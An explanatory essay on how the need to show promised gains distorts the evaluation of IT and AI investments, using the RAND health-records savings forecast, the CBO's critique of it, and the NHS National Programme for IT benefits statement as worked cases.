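# How benefit-realisation pressure distorts the evaluation of deployed AI

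## What benefits realisation is and how it shapes an evaluation

Benefits realisation is the management practice of listing a project's promised gains, assigning owners to them, and tracking and reporting whether they arrive. Governments, health services and large firms use it mainly for investments in information technology, now including artificial intelligence (AI) tools such as software that drafts a doctor's notes or flags patients at risk. An organisation that spends public money on a promise of savings ought to find out whether the savings came, but the same organisation, and often the same few people, needs the answer to be yes. That need can affect what they count, what they compare it with, who does the counting and when they stop. This can happen without anyone lying, and much of it can occur through choices that look administrative.

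### Where the practice came from

In British health care, the term "benefits realisation" dates from the early 1990s, when the National Health Service (NHS) was piloting Hospital Information Support Systems, which joined patient records, test ordering and administration within a hospital. Casey and Waring (2014), in *Towards A Critical Approach to Benefits Realisation of Information Systems in the NHS*, trace it to 1992 guidance, under which benefits "must be identified and their realisation must be planned and monitored". The pilots showed why someone might want such a rule, since the NHS spent £100 million on them and got £3 million of benefits. The National Audit Office, which audits public spending, judged them a waste of money in 1996.

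NHS bodies have since redefined the term several times. In 1995 it was "an assessment and evaluation process". By 2013 one NHS institute was calling it a tool for making sure that planned benefits are achieved. Securing a benefit is a different job from evaluating it, and people responsible for securing a benefit are not well placed to find out whether it occurred.

Public bodies adopted benefits realisation because a project could finish on time and on budget and still improve nothing. The Infrastructure and Projects Authority's *Guide for Effective Benefits Management in Major Projects* (2017), written for British officials, treats measurable improvement as part of a project's success, and the Authority expected the largest government projects to report their benefits every quarter. However, Smith, Burton-Jones and Sullivan (2020), in *From benefits idealisation to value optimisation*,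 compared 25 articles on benefits management with 12 reviews of electronic medical record projects. They concluded that governments had written the approach into policy without strong support for it, while health services were under growing pressure to show that promised benefits had materialised.

### The cycle, step by step

The cycle starts with a *business case*, which justifies a purchase by comparing its forecast benefits with its forecast costs. The UK government's *Green Book* (2026), its guidance on appraising public spending, requires officials to compare each option with "business as usual", the outcome they expect if current arrangements continue. They must also correct for *optimism bias*, the unintentional tendency of forecasts to overstate benefits and understate costs and delays. To do this, they raise the estimated costs and timescales and lower the estimated benefits by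 a percentage, ideally the average error in their own organisation's past forecasts.

*Strategic misrepresentation* is the deliberate version, in which someone overstates benefits or understates costs to win approval. Bent Flyvbjerg and two colleagues used the title of a 2002 article on the costs of public works to ask "error or lie?" Honest and deliberate misstatements look the same in a spreadsheet. The percentage correction suits only honest errors, because a forecaster who expects a cut can inflate the estimate beforehand to offset it.

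The project team next draws up a *benefits register*, which lists each planned benefit with the person responsible, due date, measure, starting value and current value. The team begins with everything that anyone hopes for or fears, then prunes the list by each item's contribution to the project's objectives, importance to the people affected, reach and scale. Ease of measurement is supposed to come last, but it still matters a good deal because, under the Authority's rules, a team cannot claim a benefit it cannot measure. Teams therefore use a *proxy measure*, an easily counted quantity that stands in for the outcome that matters, as when they count logins to represent better care. The Authority accepts proxies if they come with caveats.

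The Authority also recommends one measure per benefit, partly because several measures may move in different directions and leave it unclear whether the benefit has occurred. This is good advice for a manager who has to report on the benefit, but an evaluator loses useful evidence, since disagreement between two measures of the same benefit is a sign that one of them is misleading.

The team then takes a *baseline*, the measurements against which it will judge change, before switching the system on. Baselines need staff and money before they produce any results, and the Authority lists failing to set those resources aside as a common problem. After *deployment*, each benefit's owner compares current figures with the baseline, a stage called *tracking*. Finally, the board or ministry that approved the purchase receives a *benefits report*.

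Because many gains appear only after a project has closed, the Authority suggests building benefits targets into budgets beforehand. A department whose budget has already been cut by the promised saving will have to stay within the smaller budget, whether by using the new tool or by leaving posts empty, and the accounts will show the saving either way.

In the benefits cycle, harms are called *disbenefits*. The Authority wants teams to identify and measure them as they do benefits, and it admits that teams are often reluctant to raise them. It also tells teams to leave out minor disbenefits that are difficult to measure. That is reasonable for a motorway, but less so for software that occasionally puts a wrong sentence into a medical record, because each error may be minor and hard to detect while the combined harm is not minor.

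Organisations may follow these practices only in part. Isik, Nilsson and colleagues (2024), in *Benefits realization in digital transformation*, interviewed 23 managers and staff in two large public health care organisations in Sweden. In one, 70% of those interviewed did not know the project model that set out responsibility for benefits, and several said that follow-up after a project was weak or absent. The other had its own calculation method for investments above €50,000, and several people there thought it worked well. But a senior manager there had not found a large IT project that achieved its stated benefits. Isik and colleagues also found that the organisation's reporting of performance indicators drifted away from the benefits themselves. Two organisations cannot represent a sector, but the pattern of careful forecasts and patchy follow-up may also occur elsewhere.

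### Tracking is not evaluation

Tracking answers the question of whether the promised gain is arriving. Evaluation asks what the system caused, good and bad, including things that nobody promised. The difference lies in the comparison:

Tracked change = value after deployment − baseline

Effect of the system = value after deployment − counterfactual

The *counterfactual* is what would have happened without the system. Nobody can observe it, so evaluators estimate it, for example from similar wards that did not get the tool or, better, from a trial that assigns the tool at random. Suppose doctors on some wards took 30 minutes to write a discharge letter before an AI drafting tool arrived and now take 20. The tracked gain is 10 minutes. But if the hospital shortened its letter template in the same month, and wards without the tool went from 30 minutes to 24, the tool accounts for about 4 of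 those 10 minutes. Tracking can also understate the tool's effect, for example if letters were getting longer everywhere.

Tracking often replaces evaluation for fairly ordinary reasons. It uses figures the organisation already collects, has a named owner and a due date, and answers the approving body's question. A counterfactual requires some people to go without the tool for a while, which a quick roll-out rules out. The Authority's approach is to define benefits specifically enough for a team to attribute them to the project. Where causes are harder to separate, it suggests working with evaluation teams, "if they are in place". Attribution therefore depends largely on how the team words the register, and nobody has to test it.

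Medicine has a separate tradition for the causal question. *Health technology assessment* (HTA) is the structured appraisal of a health technology's effects, harms and costs against current care, made to inform a decision on its use. Its common unit of health gain is the *quality-adjusted life year* (QALY), one year of life in full health; a year in a state that people value at half of full health counts as 0.5. When a technology replaces current care, assessors calculate:

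Cost per QALY = (cost of new care − cost of current care) ÷ (QALYs with new care − QALYs with current care)

If a tool adds £300 to the cost of each patient's care and 0.02 QALYs to each patient's health, the cost per QALY is £15,000. Assessors usually need a decision model, which projects costs and health beyond the study period, to estimate these two quantities. Unlike a benefits register, the formula always includes harm to patients. Staff time saved counts as a cost avoided, but it cannot hide a loss of health. If a technology saves money but leaves patients worse off, the ratio is money saved per QALY lost, so the reader has to know whether a given ratio means that or cost per QALY gained.

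### From a claim to its value

Benefits differ in what an organisation can do with them. A *cash-releasing benefit* lowers actual spending, such as film no longer bought for X-rays. A *non-cash-releasing benefit* is freed capacity, usually staff time, that lowers no bill and has value only if someone puts it to use. Beyond these lie gains to patients and the public, and the NHS sorted the benefits of its National Programme for IT along similar lines. The claims for AI tools in offices and clinics mostly concern time, so they mostly belong to the non-cash-releasing kind. To get from such a claim to a value takes a chain of multiplications:

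Net value = users × share who use the tool × time saved per use × number of uses × share of that time put to use × value of the time − costs − harms

Suppose an employer buys an AI writing assistant for 1,000 staff. In a pilot, users report saving 12 minutes a day, or 40 hours over a year of 200 working days. At £30 an hour, that comes to £1.2 million a year for all 1,000 staff, and this figure is likely to appear in the press release. But if only half the staff use the tool, they save 20,000 hours, and if they put only half of that time to productive use, the benefit is 10,000 hours, worth £300,000. Licences and training cost £240,000, and correcting the tool's mistakes costs another £30,000. The net value is £30,000 a year, one-fortieth of the £1.2 million, and none of it is cash unless the employer reduces its spending.

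The result also depends heavily on how the minutes were measured. If the true saving is 9 minutes a day rather than 12, the £300,000 falls to £225,000 and the employer loses £45,000 a year. A *self-reported time saving* is a user's own estimate. *Audit-log data* are time-stamped records of what users do in a computer system. They don't depend on users' memory or goodwill, but they miss work done away from the screen. The share of saved time put to use is even harder to observe, and a benefits report can leave it out without anyone noticing, which amounts to assuming it is 100%.

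### Does interest affect findings?

These are the points where a need for good news could influence an evaluation. Three bodies of evidence bear on whether it does.

*Effects of Computerized Clinical Decision Support Systems on Practitioner Performance and Patient Outcomes* (Garg, Adhikari and colleagues, 2005) reviewed 100 controlled trials of a forerunner of today's clinical AI, software that matches a patient's details against a store of medical knowledge and gives the clinician advice. A trial counted as a success if at least half of the outcomes it measured improved significantly. The software improved what clinicians did in 51 of 69 trials (74%) when the people who ran the trial had also developed it, and in 5 of 18 (28%) when they had not. The reviewers had predicted such a gap before they looked, and adjusting for the quality of the trials barely changed it.

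Garg and colleagues do not treat this as proof of bias. Their possible explanations include biased assessment of outcomes and selective publication of successes, but also a developer's enthusiasm, better training and technical support, and software that fitted the place where it was built. If the last three are right, the developers' trials were accurate about their own hospitals, and the error would be to expect the same result elsewhere. The size of the gap is also very uncertain, with only 18 independent trials. The adjusted odds of success were 6.6 times higher for developers, with a confidence interval from 1.7 to 26.7. *Features of effective computerised clinical decision support systems* (Roshanov, Fernandes and colleagues, 2013) found the same association across 162 randomised trials, with odds 4.35 times higher (interval 1.66 to 11.44). This is not fully independent confirmation,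 because the two teams had members in common and their reviews must share many of the older trials.

The 2005 review also illustrates the risk of relying on proxies. Clinicians' performance improved in 62 of the 97 trials that measured it (64%), while patients' outcomes improved in only 7 of 52 (13%). Many of the trials were too small to detect a change in patients' health, so the gap does not show that the systems failed to help patients. However, it does suggest that a project can report better clinician performance much more readily than better patient outcomes.

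*You Want Me to Do WHAT?* (Morris and Clark, 2013) reports an anonymous survey sent to a random sample of more than 2,500 members of the American Evaluation Association. Of those who replied, 42% had been pressured by a stakeholder to misrepresent findings, usually to make them look better, and 70% of that group had been pressured more than once. They believed that the pressure led to actual misrepresentation in 16% of episodes. Pressure therefore seems to be common, but evaluators seem to give in to it much less often. Only 37% of the sample replied, and people who had been pressured may have been more likely to do so. The 16% figure also relies on evaluators' judgement of incidents they were involved in themselves.

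In *Prone to Pressure* (Social Science Space, 2016), Lyn Pleger and Fritz Sager summarise a comparison of surveys from the United States, Britain, Germany and Switzerland. In all four countries, the person who most often tried to influence the evaluator was the one who had hired them. Pleger and Sager add that "pressure" is a subjective word, and that an evaluator may feel interference where the client sees ordinary cooperation. Influence can even improve a report, as when a hospital manager points out that the evaluator has misread a data field. Pleger and Sager (2018) include this possibility in their model of influence in *Betterment, undermining, support and distortion*.

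The third body of evidence suggests when influence matters. *Evaluation under contract* (2014), by the LSE GV314 Group of staff and students at the London School of Economics, surveyed academics who had done commissioned research for British government departments and received 204 replies, a 57% response rate. About half of the respondents said officials had asked for substantial changes to their draft, meaning changes to the interpretation of findings or the weight given to them. Most of those reached a compromise, yet their final reports were not significantly more favourable than those of researchers who had not been asked for changes.

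The share of reports supporting the policy was 23% when the researchers devised the research questions themselves, 50% when the department set them, and 57% when the two sides worked them out together. No later form of involvement that the group examined made a comparable difference.

The survey has its limits, some of which the LSE GV314 Group points out. It relies on the accounts of academics, who have an interest in appearing to have stood firm. It covers one country and leaves out commercial consultants, who did not answer the group's early approaches. A supportive report may also be correct, and departments may write tighter specifications for the programmes they understand best, which could also be the ones that work. Even so, the pattern fits the benefits cycle, where the decisive choices come in the register and the baseline, long before anyone drafts a report. One respondent said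 that a department's refusal to allow a comparison with a realistic control group made the answer from an experiment "not worth having".

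## The forecast of $81 billion in savings from American health records

In 2005, researchers at the RAND Corporation, a non-profit research organisation in California, estimated that electronic medical records could eventually save the United States more than $81 billion a year, when the country spent about $1.7 trillion a year on health. They published the estimate in a research article, *Can Electronic Medical Record Systems Transform Health Care?* (Hillestad, Bigelow and colleagues, 2005). There was no project to approve, and no one was responsible for delivering the benefits. The article nevertheless came to serve as a business case when the federal government considered paying doctors and hospitals to install the systems.

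### How the researchers built the figure

For *Extrapolating Evidence of Health Information Technology Savings and Costs*, Girosi, Meili and Scoville (2005) searched mainly peer-reviewed studies, added some reports that had not been peer-reviewed, and used expert opinion to check part of what they found. Where studies disagreed about the size of a saving, they treated the spread of results as a range of possible values and generally reported the mean. Where they had only a few useful articles, they assumed a similar spread. The search identified ten sources of savings, five in hospitals and five in doctors' offices and clinics.

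Next came an adoption curve. About 20–25% of hospitals and 15–20% of doctors' offices had electronic records when the study began, and the team assumed that 90% would have them after 15 years, a pace based on how other industries had taken up complex technology. The last step scaled the evidence to the whole country. In simplified form:

National saving = spending on an activity × reduction found in the studies × rise in the share of providers using the system

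Suppose hospitals and clinics spend $100 billion a year on some activity, the studies report a 10% reduction, and adoption rises by 70 percentage points. The saving is $7 billion a year. The team ran calculations of this kind many times with different values drawn from the ranges. These were its average yearly savings over the 15 years:

| Setting | Source of saving | $ billion a year |
|---|---|---|
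| Hospital | Shorter stays | 19.3 |
| Hospital | Nurses' administrative time | 7.1 |
| Hospital | Drug use | 2.0 |
| Hospital | Laboratory tests | 1.6 |
| Hospital | Handling of medical records | 1.3 |
| Outpatient | Drug use | 6.2 |
| Outpatient | Radiology | 1.7 |
| Outpatient | Laboratory tests | 1.1 |
| Outpatient | Transcription of dictated notes | 0.9 |
| Outpatient | Fetching paper charts | 0.8 |

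The forecast efficiency savings average about $42 billion a year and reach $77 billion in the fifteenth year, when adoption hits 90%. Fewer harmful drug reactions would save another $1 billion in hospitals and $3.5 billion outside them, bringing the total to just over $81 billion. Shorter hospital stays account for almost half of the efficiency savings, so the forecast depends heavily on them.

Girosi and his co-authors estimated savings of about $628 billion over 15 years and costs of about $115 billion. They pointed out that the investment would therefore pay for itself even if a large part of the savings were never achieved. On these figures, the country would break even with less than a fifth of the forecast savings, and this wide margin is a strength of the work.

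Hillestad and colleagues also acknowledged that most of the savings would go to insurers, including about $23 billion a year to Medicare, the federal insurance programme for older people. Hospitals and doctors would buy the systems and then lose income as patients needed fewer services. The researchers added that providers might use the freed capacity to improve care instead of cutting spending, which would make those savings non-cash-releasing.

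The researchers' "potential" savings assumed that providers adopted connected systems widely and used them effectively, alongside appropriate changes in health care. The researchers estimated what could happen and said explicitly that they were not making predictions. Within days, a Commonwealth Fund (2005) newsletter weakened these qualifications, reporting that widespread and effective use "would slice $162 billion a year" from the nation's health bill. The $162 billion figure came from the researchers' suggestion that preventing and managing chronic disease might double the savings.

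That suggestion was weaker than the rest. The 2005 article put the net savings from prevention and disease management at around $40 billion a year. But Hillestad (2008), in *The Potential Benefits and Costs of Increased Adoption of Health Information Technology*, told a Senate committee that the team had not estimated cost savings from healthier patients, because preventing a disease can raise or lower spending.

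### The Congressional Budget Office's objections

The Congressional Budget Office (CBO) estimates the cost of proposed laws for Congress. In May 2008 it published *Evidence on the Costs and Benefits of Health Information Technology*, which explained why legislators should not use the RAND figure to judge a bill. CBO did not calculate a corrected total, but the $7 billion example above shows how each of its main objections would change the total.

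The CBO began from the point that RAND had estimated a potential effect, while Congress needed an estimate of the likely one. Most American doctors earned a fee for each service, so a doctor who used an electronic record to avoid repeating a test saved the insurer money but might lose income. Doctors therefore had little reason to use the records that way. RAND had left out this problem by assuming "appropriate changes in health care". If only half of the new users had any incentive to use the system to lower spending, the $7 billion would fall to $3.5 billion.

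The objection about missing studies is more serious, because it concerns the evidence rather than the question. The researchers interpreted findings of no effect or a negative effect as "likely being attributable to ineffective or not-yet-effective implementation", and built their estimate on the positive studies. The CBO thought they should have counted, among other results, a 2005 study of two regions of Kaiser Permanente, a large organisation that combines insurance, hospitals and doctors. That study found no fall in duplicate laboratory tests or in imaging after the regions adopted electronic records.

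If half of all studies find a 10% reduction and half find none, the average is 5%, and the $7 billion falls to $3.5 billion. Poor implementation may well explain some null results. But the researchers had no matching rule for discarding favourable studies, some of which may have come from hospitals with unusually good or enthusiastic staff. Discarding only unfavourable results raises the average, even if the explanation for each one is plausible.

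RAND compared a future with 90% adoption with one in which adoption stayed at its 2004 level, but the CBO expected more doctors and hospitals to buy the systems whatever Congress did. If adoption would have risen by 40 of the 70 percentage points anyway, a new law would account for only the remaining 30, and for three-sevenths of the savings if they rose in proportion to adoption. The $81 billion therefore can't be presented as the return on legislation. This doesn't make the technology less useful, and the ratio of savings to costs might hardly change, because the law would also account for less of the cost.

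Allowing for the missing studies and the baseline would cut the example from $7 billion to $1.5 billion. Halving it again for weak incentives would probably be unfair to RAND, since those incentives may explain some of the null results.

The CBO also examined the larger lines in the table, including savings from shorter hospital stays. RAND had assumed that making stays 5% shorter would cut their cost by 5%. But if a computer shortens a stay only by speeding up a test, the hospital still pays for the test. Hospitals also shorten stays by moving patients to nursing facilities, which shifts part of the cost to those facilities. The evidence for shorter stays came from three studies. Two covered a single hospital each and found reductions of 5% and 30%. The third used data from 1996, when hospitals were cutting costs for other reasons.

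RAND based its estimate of savings on drugs outside hospital on two unpublished consultancy studies and the opinions of an expert panel. It also assumed that small practices, where about half of all doctors worked, could save on paper charts by cutting staff. But the person who fetches charts in a small office usually also handles billing and appointments.

The CBO still saw potential benefits in the systems, and said electronic warnings could cut laboratory tests by about 6%. It cited hospital studies in which medication errors fell by 50% to more than 90%, and a few that found no fall in harmful drug reactions. Overall, it judged that adopting more technology would generally not produce significant savings by itself, and that the most promising results came from organisations, like Kaiser, that kept the money they saved.

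### RAND's reply

Nextgov's *Feud erupts over forecasts of health IT's long-term costs* reported that RAND answered with a letter signed by Hillestad and the head of RAND's health research. They stressed that the study was peer reviewed and its methods were open, and complained that the CBO had offered no alternative way to measure the savings. In a technical attachment, *Some Concerns About the CBO Study on Evidence of HIT Costs and Benefits*, RAND called its estimate conservative because it left out gains from medical research, simpler billing and better management of chronic illness. RAND invited the CBO to change any assumption it disliked and run the models again.

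On the missing studies, RAND acknowledged leaving out "a few cases of negative effects (primarily errors)" and assumed that systems with such effects would not spread. That assumption is reasonable for a competitive market, but weaker for one where, by RAND's own account, the buyers receive few of the benefits. RAND's answer also addressed only harmful results, although the 2005 article had treated findings of no effect in the same way, and those matter more for an average.

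RAND denied that its baseline was fixed to 2004, since its study had followed adoption along a 15-year curve. It accepted that the savings would differ if adoption reached a new level in the meantime. The CBO's director, Peter Orszag, replied on the agency's blog in *The RAND health IT study redux* (2008) that nothing in RAND's letter changed the agency's conclusions. He explained that the CBO compares what would happen under a bill with what would happen under existing law. RAND's curve described the ordinary spread of a technology, so much of the $81 billion in savings would come without any bill, if they came at all.

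RAND had also estimated what a particular policy would save. This was closer to what Congress needed than the $81 billion figure, which was not an estimate of a policy's effect. In his testimony, Hillestad described a subsidy of $1.50 for each patient visit, paid to doctors for three years. It would cost about $2 billion and yield about $16 billion over 15 years by speeding up adoption. That is an excellent return if the underlying savings are right, but it is only a tenth of the roughly $159 billion that the 2005 study had forecast for outpatient care over the same period. A larger subsidy might have achieved more.

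Cerner and General Electric, which sold medical record systems, sponsored the 2005 study together with Hewlett-Packard, Johnson & Johnson and Xerox. Orszag wrote that the CBO's concern was with the analysis and how people had presented it in policy debates, not with the funding. This was the stronger position, because a sponsor's interest is a reason to check the assumptions, and the CBO had checked them. Nothing in the exchange shows that the sponsors chose the question. Still, the survey of British commissioned research in the previous section found the sharpest differences in who had set the questions, and a seller would be happy to see an estimate of what these systems could save if everything went well.

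### Paying for use

The CBO's objections had been public for nine months when Congress passed the Health Information Technology for Economic and Clinical Health (HITECH) Act in February 2009 as part of its economic stimulus package. In *What It Will Take to Achieve the As-Yet-Unfulfilled Promises*, the RAND researchers Kellermann and Jones (2013) reassessed the forecast and credited the 2005 article with helping to energise federal efforts on adoption. The stimulus package had other purposes, however, and the Act might have passed without any forecast.

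The Act promised payments to doctors and hospitals that showed "meaningful use" of a certified system. A hospital could receive between $2 million and $10 million, according to *Texas hospitals with higher health information technology expenditures have higher revenue*. *The Effect of Adoption of an Electronic Health Record on Duplicate Testing* reports that doctors and hospitals without a certified system would lose 1% of their Medicare payments from 2015, with the penalty rising to 3% over three years. By 2018 the programme had cost more than $30 billion.

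To qualify, providers had to certify that they met a list of objectives. *Association of the Meaningful Use Electronic Health Record Incentive Program* reports 15 core objectives for clinicians in the first stage, which concentrated on recording and reporting information electronically. For example, doctors had to keep an up-to-date list of health problems for more than 80% of their patients, record smoking status for more than half of their adult and teenage patients, and enter drug orders by computer for more than 30% of patients on medication. The second stage required more functions and encouraged clinicians to use the information to improve care.

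There were good reasons for choosing these proxy measures. The government could check them, a doctor could control them, and a practice could meet them within a year, whereas an effect on patients' health might take a decade to appear. A practice also needs to know who smokes before it can help them stop. But it could meet the smoking objective without helping anyone to stop, and could enter every order by computer while ordering exactly the same drugs and tests. No objective required spending to fall, so the programme paid for the adoption assumed in RAND's calculation without requiring the saving per user.

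Some providers had reason to increase health spending. *Why Has Health Information Technology Been Ineffective?* (2013), a post about the reassessment on the economics blog Conversable Economist, cites a *New York Times* finding that hospitals received $1 billion more from Medicare in 2010 than five years earlier, at least partly because they had changed the billing codes they assigned to emergency patients. Electronic records make it easier to document each service, and so to charge for it. Some of the charges may have been for work that hospitals had previously done without payment, but they still added to Medicare's costs, and the forecast savings were supposed to be Medicare's.

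### What the systems achieved

The share of hospitals with electronic records rose from 9.4% in 2008 to 83.8% in 2015, according to *Forecasting the Maturation of Electronic Health Record Functions Among US Hospitals*. How much of this increase the Act caused is still debated, for the reason the CBO gave in 2008.

The results are better for patients than for budgets. *The Impact of Health Information Sharing on Hospital Costs* summarises earlier research as mixed but mostly favourable, with studies finding lower mortality, fewer complications and fewer unnecessary tests. Some also found lower costs, but one found no effect on quality or cost, and another found higher costs, especially in places with little IT expertise.

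The most direct test of the federal programme compares hospitals that reached the meaningful-use standard with those that did not. *Association of Electronic Health Record Use Above Meaningful Use Thresholds* (2020) reviews this work and reports that reaching the standard had no detectable effect on spending per patient or on hospitals' operating margins. The evidence for improved safety is stronger, but those studies mostly compared hospitals with full electronic records to hospitals with few or none. Large, urban teaching hospitals also tended to qualify early and small rural ones late, so some of the difference found in a simple comparison comes from the type of hospital rather than the software.

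These findings are compatible. A hospital may prevent a harmful drug reaction, which is a gain whatever its effect on spending, and still spend as much per patient as before. A study of one function, such as a warning about a duplicate test, can also find a saving too small to show up in total spending. The findings do not, however, support a saving on the scale of the forecast.

### "It was badly implemented"

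Kellermann and Jones checked each of the conditions behind the word "potential". Systems from different suppliers could not exchange records, and only about 40% of doctors and 27% of hospitals had even a basic system. Few clinicians liked the products, which suppliers had designed largely for documentation and billing. Insurers still mostly paid a fee for each service. Kellermann and Jones concluded that the predictions had not come true, but "not because of shortcomings in their analysis". They blamed how the industry had designed, installed and used the systems, and argued that the benefits should follow once the conditions were met. In RAND's *More Changes in Health Care Needed to Fulfill Promise* (2013), Kellermann said that slow adoption and unchanged working practices were delaying the gains. Economists have made a similar argument about delayed gains from computing in general.

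This argument has considerable merit. Hillestad and his colleagues published the conditions in 2005, before anyone knew the results, and a forecast that depends on four conditions does not fail because three of them were not met. The CBO itself thought that payment methods held back the savings. Both Kellermann and Jones and RAND's announcement mention that annual health spending had grown by $800 billion since 2005. This popular piece of evidence does not count against the forecast, because spending would have grown without electronic records, and the forecast was about how much less it would grow with them.

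However, the defence shares a weakness with the original method. In 2005 the researchers excluded studies that found no saving, on the ground that the systems had probably been implemented badly. In 2013 Kellermann and Jones also attributed the missing national savings to poor implementation. Because unfavourable results were explained this way both times, they could neither lower the forecast when it was made nor count against it later.

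The claim that systems save money when "used effectively" can be tested only if effective use can be identified without looking at the savings, for example by checking whether clinicians see the warnings, trust them and act on them. If the only sign of effective use is that money was saved, the claim is circular and no hospital could disprove it. A hospital buys a product together with its confusing menus and its inability to exchange records, so those faults are part of what the technology does, at least until someone sells a better version. Bad design is therefore not quite the separate excuse that Kellermann and Jones make it.

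Slow adoption can no longer explain much of the missing savings. More than 95% of hospitals had certified systems by 2017, yet the comparisons of hospitals that met the federal standard still found no effect on spending per patient. Other possible explanations are poor connections between systems, poor use and fee-for-service payment. The Kaiser study is some evidence against the last of these, because Kaiser had a strong financial reason to eliminate duplicate tests and its new records did not reduce them. The CBO noted that Kaiser might already have eliminated most of the waste by other means. That is plausible, but it would imply that part of the forecast savings is available without buying the software.

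Evidence could count against the implementation claim if its defenders defined good implementation in advance, without mentioning savings. They might specify that doctors can open records from other hospitals and follow a stated share of the warnings, and that the hospital keeps what it saves. They would also state how much they expect hospitals to save and by what date. If hospitals that met those conditions then saved no more than similar hospitals without the system, the claim would be wrong.

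A buyer also needs to know what share of hospitals meet the conditions. Suppose 30% do and cut their costs by 5%, while costs at the other 70% rise by 1%. The average saving is 0.8%. The defenders would be right that the technology works when hospitals use it well, but a government that had budgeted for 5% would not get most of the savings it expected.

RAND later proposed a way to collect some of this information. *Researchers Propose Changes to Improve Research About Health Information Technology* (2015) describes a checklist on which studies would report each system's features and the setting in which people used it. Hillestad, who worked on the 2005 forecast, and Jones, who worked on its reassessment, both contributed to the proposal. The checklist would help an evaluator tell a poor system from a poor installation, provided that the evaluator decides which items matter before seeing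 the results. Otherwise the evaluator could blame the installation for almost any disappointing savings, because almost any hospital will have got something on a long checklist wrong.

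## The benefits statement of the NHS National Programme for IT

The RAND forecast estimated what a technology might save before most American hospitals had bought it, but the government in England had to account for the gains from systems it had already bought. The Department of Health launched the National Programme for IT in 2002 to give the NHS in England shared computer systems. The programme paid for a national broadband network, secure email, electronic appointment booking and prescriptions, and local systems for detailed patient records and digital X-rays and scans. Some parts worked well, but the detailed care records ran into long delays, and in September 2011 the government announced that it would break up the programme and run the parts separately.

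A month earlier, Parliament's Committee of Public Accounts had asked the Department for a statement of benefits up to March 2011. The draft it received in July 2012 covered benefits up to March 2012 and forecast them to the end of each system's life, in one case as late as 2024. The Department of Health published the finished version as *Final benefits statement for programmes previously managed under the National Programme* (2013). The committee had asked the National Audit Office to check the method first, and *Review of the final benefits statement for programmes previously managed* (2013) reports the findings. The auditors did not verify individual figures. All amounts are in 2004–05 prices.

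| Period | Costs | Benefits | Benefit per £1 spent |
|---|---|---|---|
| To March 2011 | £6.4bn | £2.7bn | £0.40 |
| To March 2012 | £7.3bn | £3.7bn | £0.50 |
| Whole life of the systems (forecast) | £9.8bn | £10.7bn | £1.10 |

The answer to the committee's original question was therefore about 40p of benefit for each pound spent. Benefits exceed costs only in the last row. A longer period is defensible, because a buyer pays for a system before gaining from it, and the Department cited European health record projects that took up to seven years to show significant benefit. But the longer period also shifted the judgement from results to forecasts by the people responsible for the programme. In the foreword, the NHS chief executive, Sir David Nicholson, called the benefits so far "in many cases, disappointing" and found "grounds for optimism" in the forecasts.

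### Where the benefits came from

The total hides large differences between the parts of the programme. These are the Department's figures, in millions of pounds:

| Part of the programme | Cost to March 2012 | Benefits to March 2012 | Forecast lifetime benefits | Share still to come |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broadband network | 848 | 675 | 712 | 5% |
| Digital X-rays and scans | 924 | 905 | 1,075 | 16% |
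| Email | 238 | 278 | 348 | 20% |
| Shared record infrastructure (the "Spine") | 1,007 | 421 | 584 | 28% |
| Appointment booking | 281 | 821 | 1,185 | 31% |
| Transfer of GP records | 35 | 15 | 32 | 53% |
| Care records, North, Midlands and East | 2,038 | 479 | 3,536 | 86% |
| Care records, London | 749 | 21 | 861 | 98% |
| Care records, South | 683 | 27 | 1,437 | 98% |
| Prescriptions and Summary Care Record | 502 | 17 | 919 | 98% |

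The programme produced substantial gains. Digital X-rays had almost paid for themselves by March 2012, partly because hospitals saved cash by no longer buying film and chemicals. The average time from taking an image to completing the report fell from 144 hours to 42. Unnecessary repeat X-rays, which expose patients to radiation, fell from about 5% to under 1%. Some of that change might have come without the programme, because hospitals elsewhere were also giving up film, but the savings on film follow directly from the switch to digital. Appointment booking returned almost three times its cost. That figure includes the value of the time patients saved on chasing referrals, a benefit to society that no other part of the programme put a price on.

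Care records, the most expensive part, had cost about £3.5 billion and returned about £0.5 billion. They accounted for three-quarters of the benefits still expected. The gains so far had come mainly from better use of administrative staff and from avoided maintenance charges, but the Department expected the later ones to come from fewer harmful incidents, lower spending on drugs and shorter hospital stays. Shorter stays were also the largest item in the RAND forecast, and the Congressional Budget Office found the evidence for them thin. The results to March 2012, even where they were good, are therefore weak evidence of whether the larger gains would follow.

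### What the auditors found

The auditors concluded that the Department had taken a structured, logical approach. It had issued guidance on what counted as a benefit, and a group of regional officials had worked out how to avoid counting the same benefit under two programmes. A benefit counted only after the system had been in place for at least 12 months. The costs were fairly certain, because the NHS had already incurred three-quarters of them.

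Some of the assumptions were very cautious. Text-message reminders had cut missed appointments by between 30% and 50% in a sample of NHS organisations, and the reported cost of a missed appointment ranged from £18 to £240. The Department used 30% and £18 for every organisation that sent reminders. For 1,000 missed appointments, that gives a saving of £5,400, while the highest figures would give £120,000. The Department also counted no benefit from the Summary Care Record, a short record for urgent care, until it covered more than 60% of the population, although some patients had benefited earlier.

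Most of the auditors' criticisms concern problems that cautious unit values cannot fix. One is that the Department had no comprehensive record of the benefits it had originally expected. The business cases for the contracts with the main local suppliers contained no formal projection of financial benefits, and the infrastructure was not expected to produce any that officials could quantify. The Department could therefore report £584 million from the Spine as an "unplanned" benefit, while nobody could add up the planned benefits that had failed to appear.

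The extrapolation is also a problem because the Department did not require NHS trusts, the organisations that run hospitals and other services, to report their benefits. For digital X-rays and electronic prescriptions, few trusts sent much information, and the programme teams scaled up from those that did. Suppose 40 of 100 trusts report an average gain of £1 million each, while the other 60 gained £0.4 million each. Scaling up gives £100 million, but the true total is £64 million. The estimate could also be too low, if the busiest and most successful trusts did not have time to report. The Department checked the replies against each other and removed outliers and double counting, but it did not go back to the evidence behind all of them, and checking the replies could not show what the other trusts would have reported.

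The statement gives no range around its totals because the programme teams extrapolated from whatever replies had arrived. The auditors said that producing a range would mean repeating the whole exercise with samples designed for calculating uncertainty. The Department instead gave two examples of how the totals could change. A year's delay to the prescription service would lower its benefits by £75 million, and an extra year of use for care records in the South would add £57 million.

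The Department's framework recommended that programme teams have their estimates independently reviewed, but none did. The Department thought that its internal review across the programmes and the Treasury's approval of each business case gave enough assurance. University researchers were studying parts of the programme in the field, but nobody asked them to check the estimates. The Treasury's approval is weaker assurance than it sounds because, according to the statement, many of the models used to estimate actual benefits "relate directly" to those in the approved business cases. If a business case assumes that each electronic transfer of a record saves 15 minutes, and the benefits report multiplies the number of transfers by the same 15 minutes, the report doesn't test whether each transfer saves that much time.

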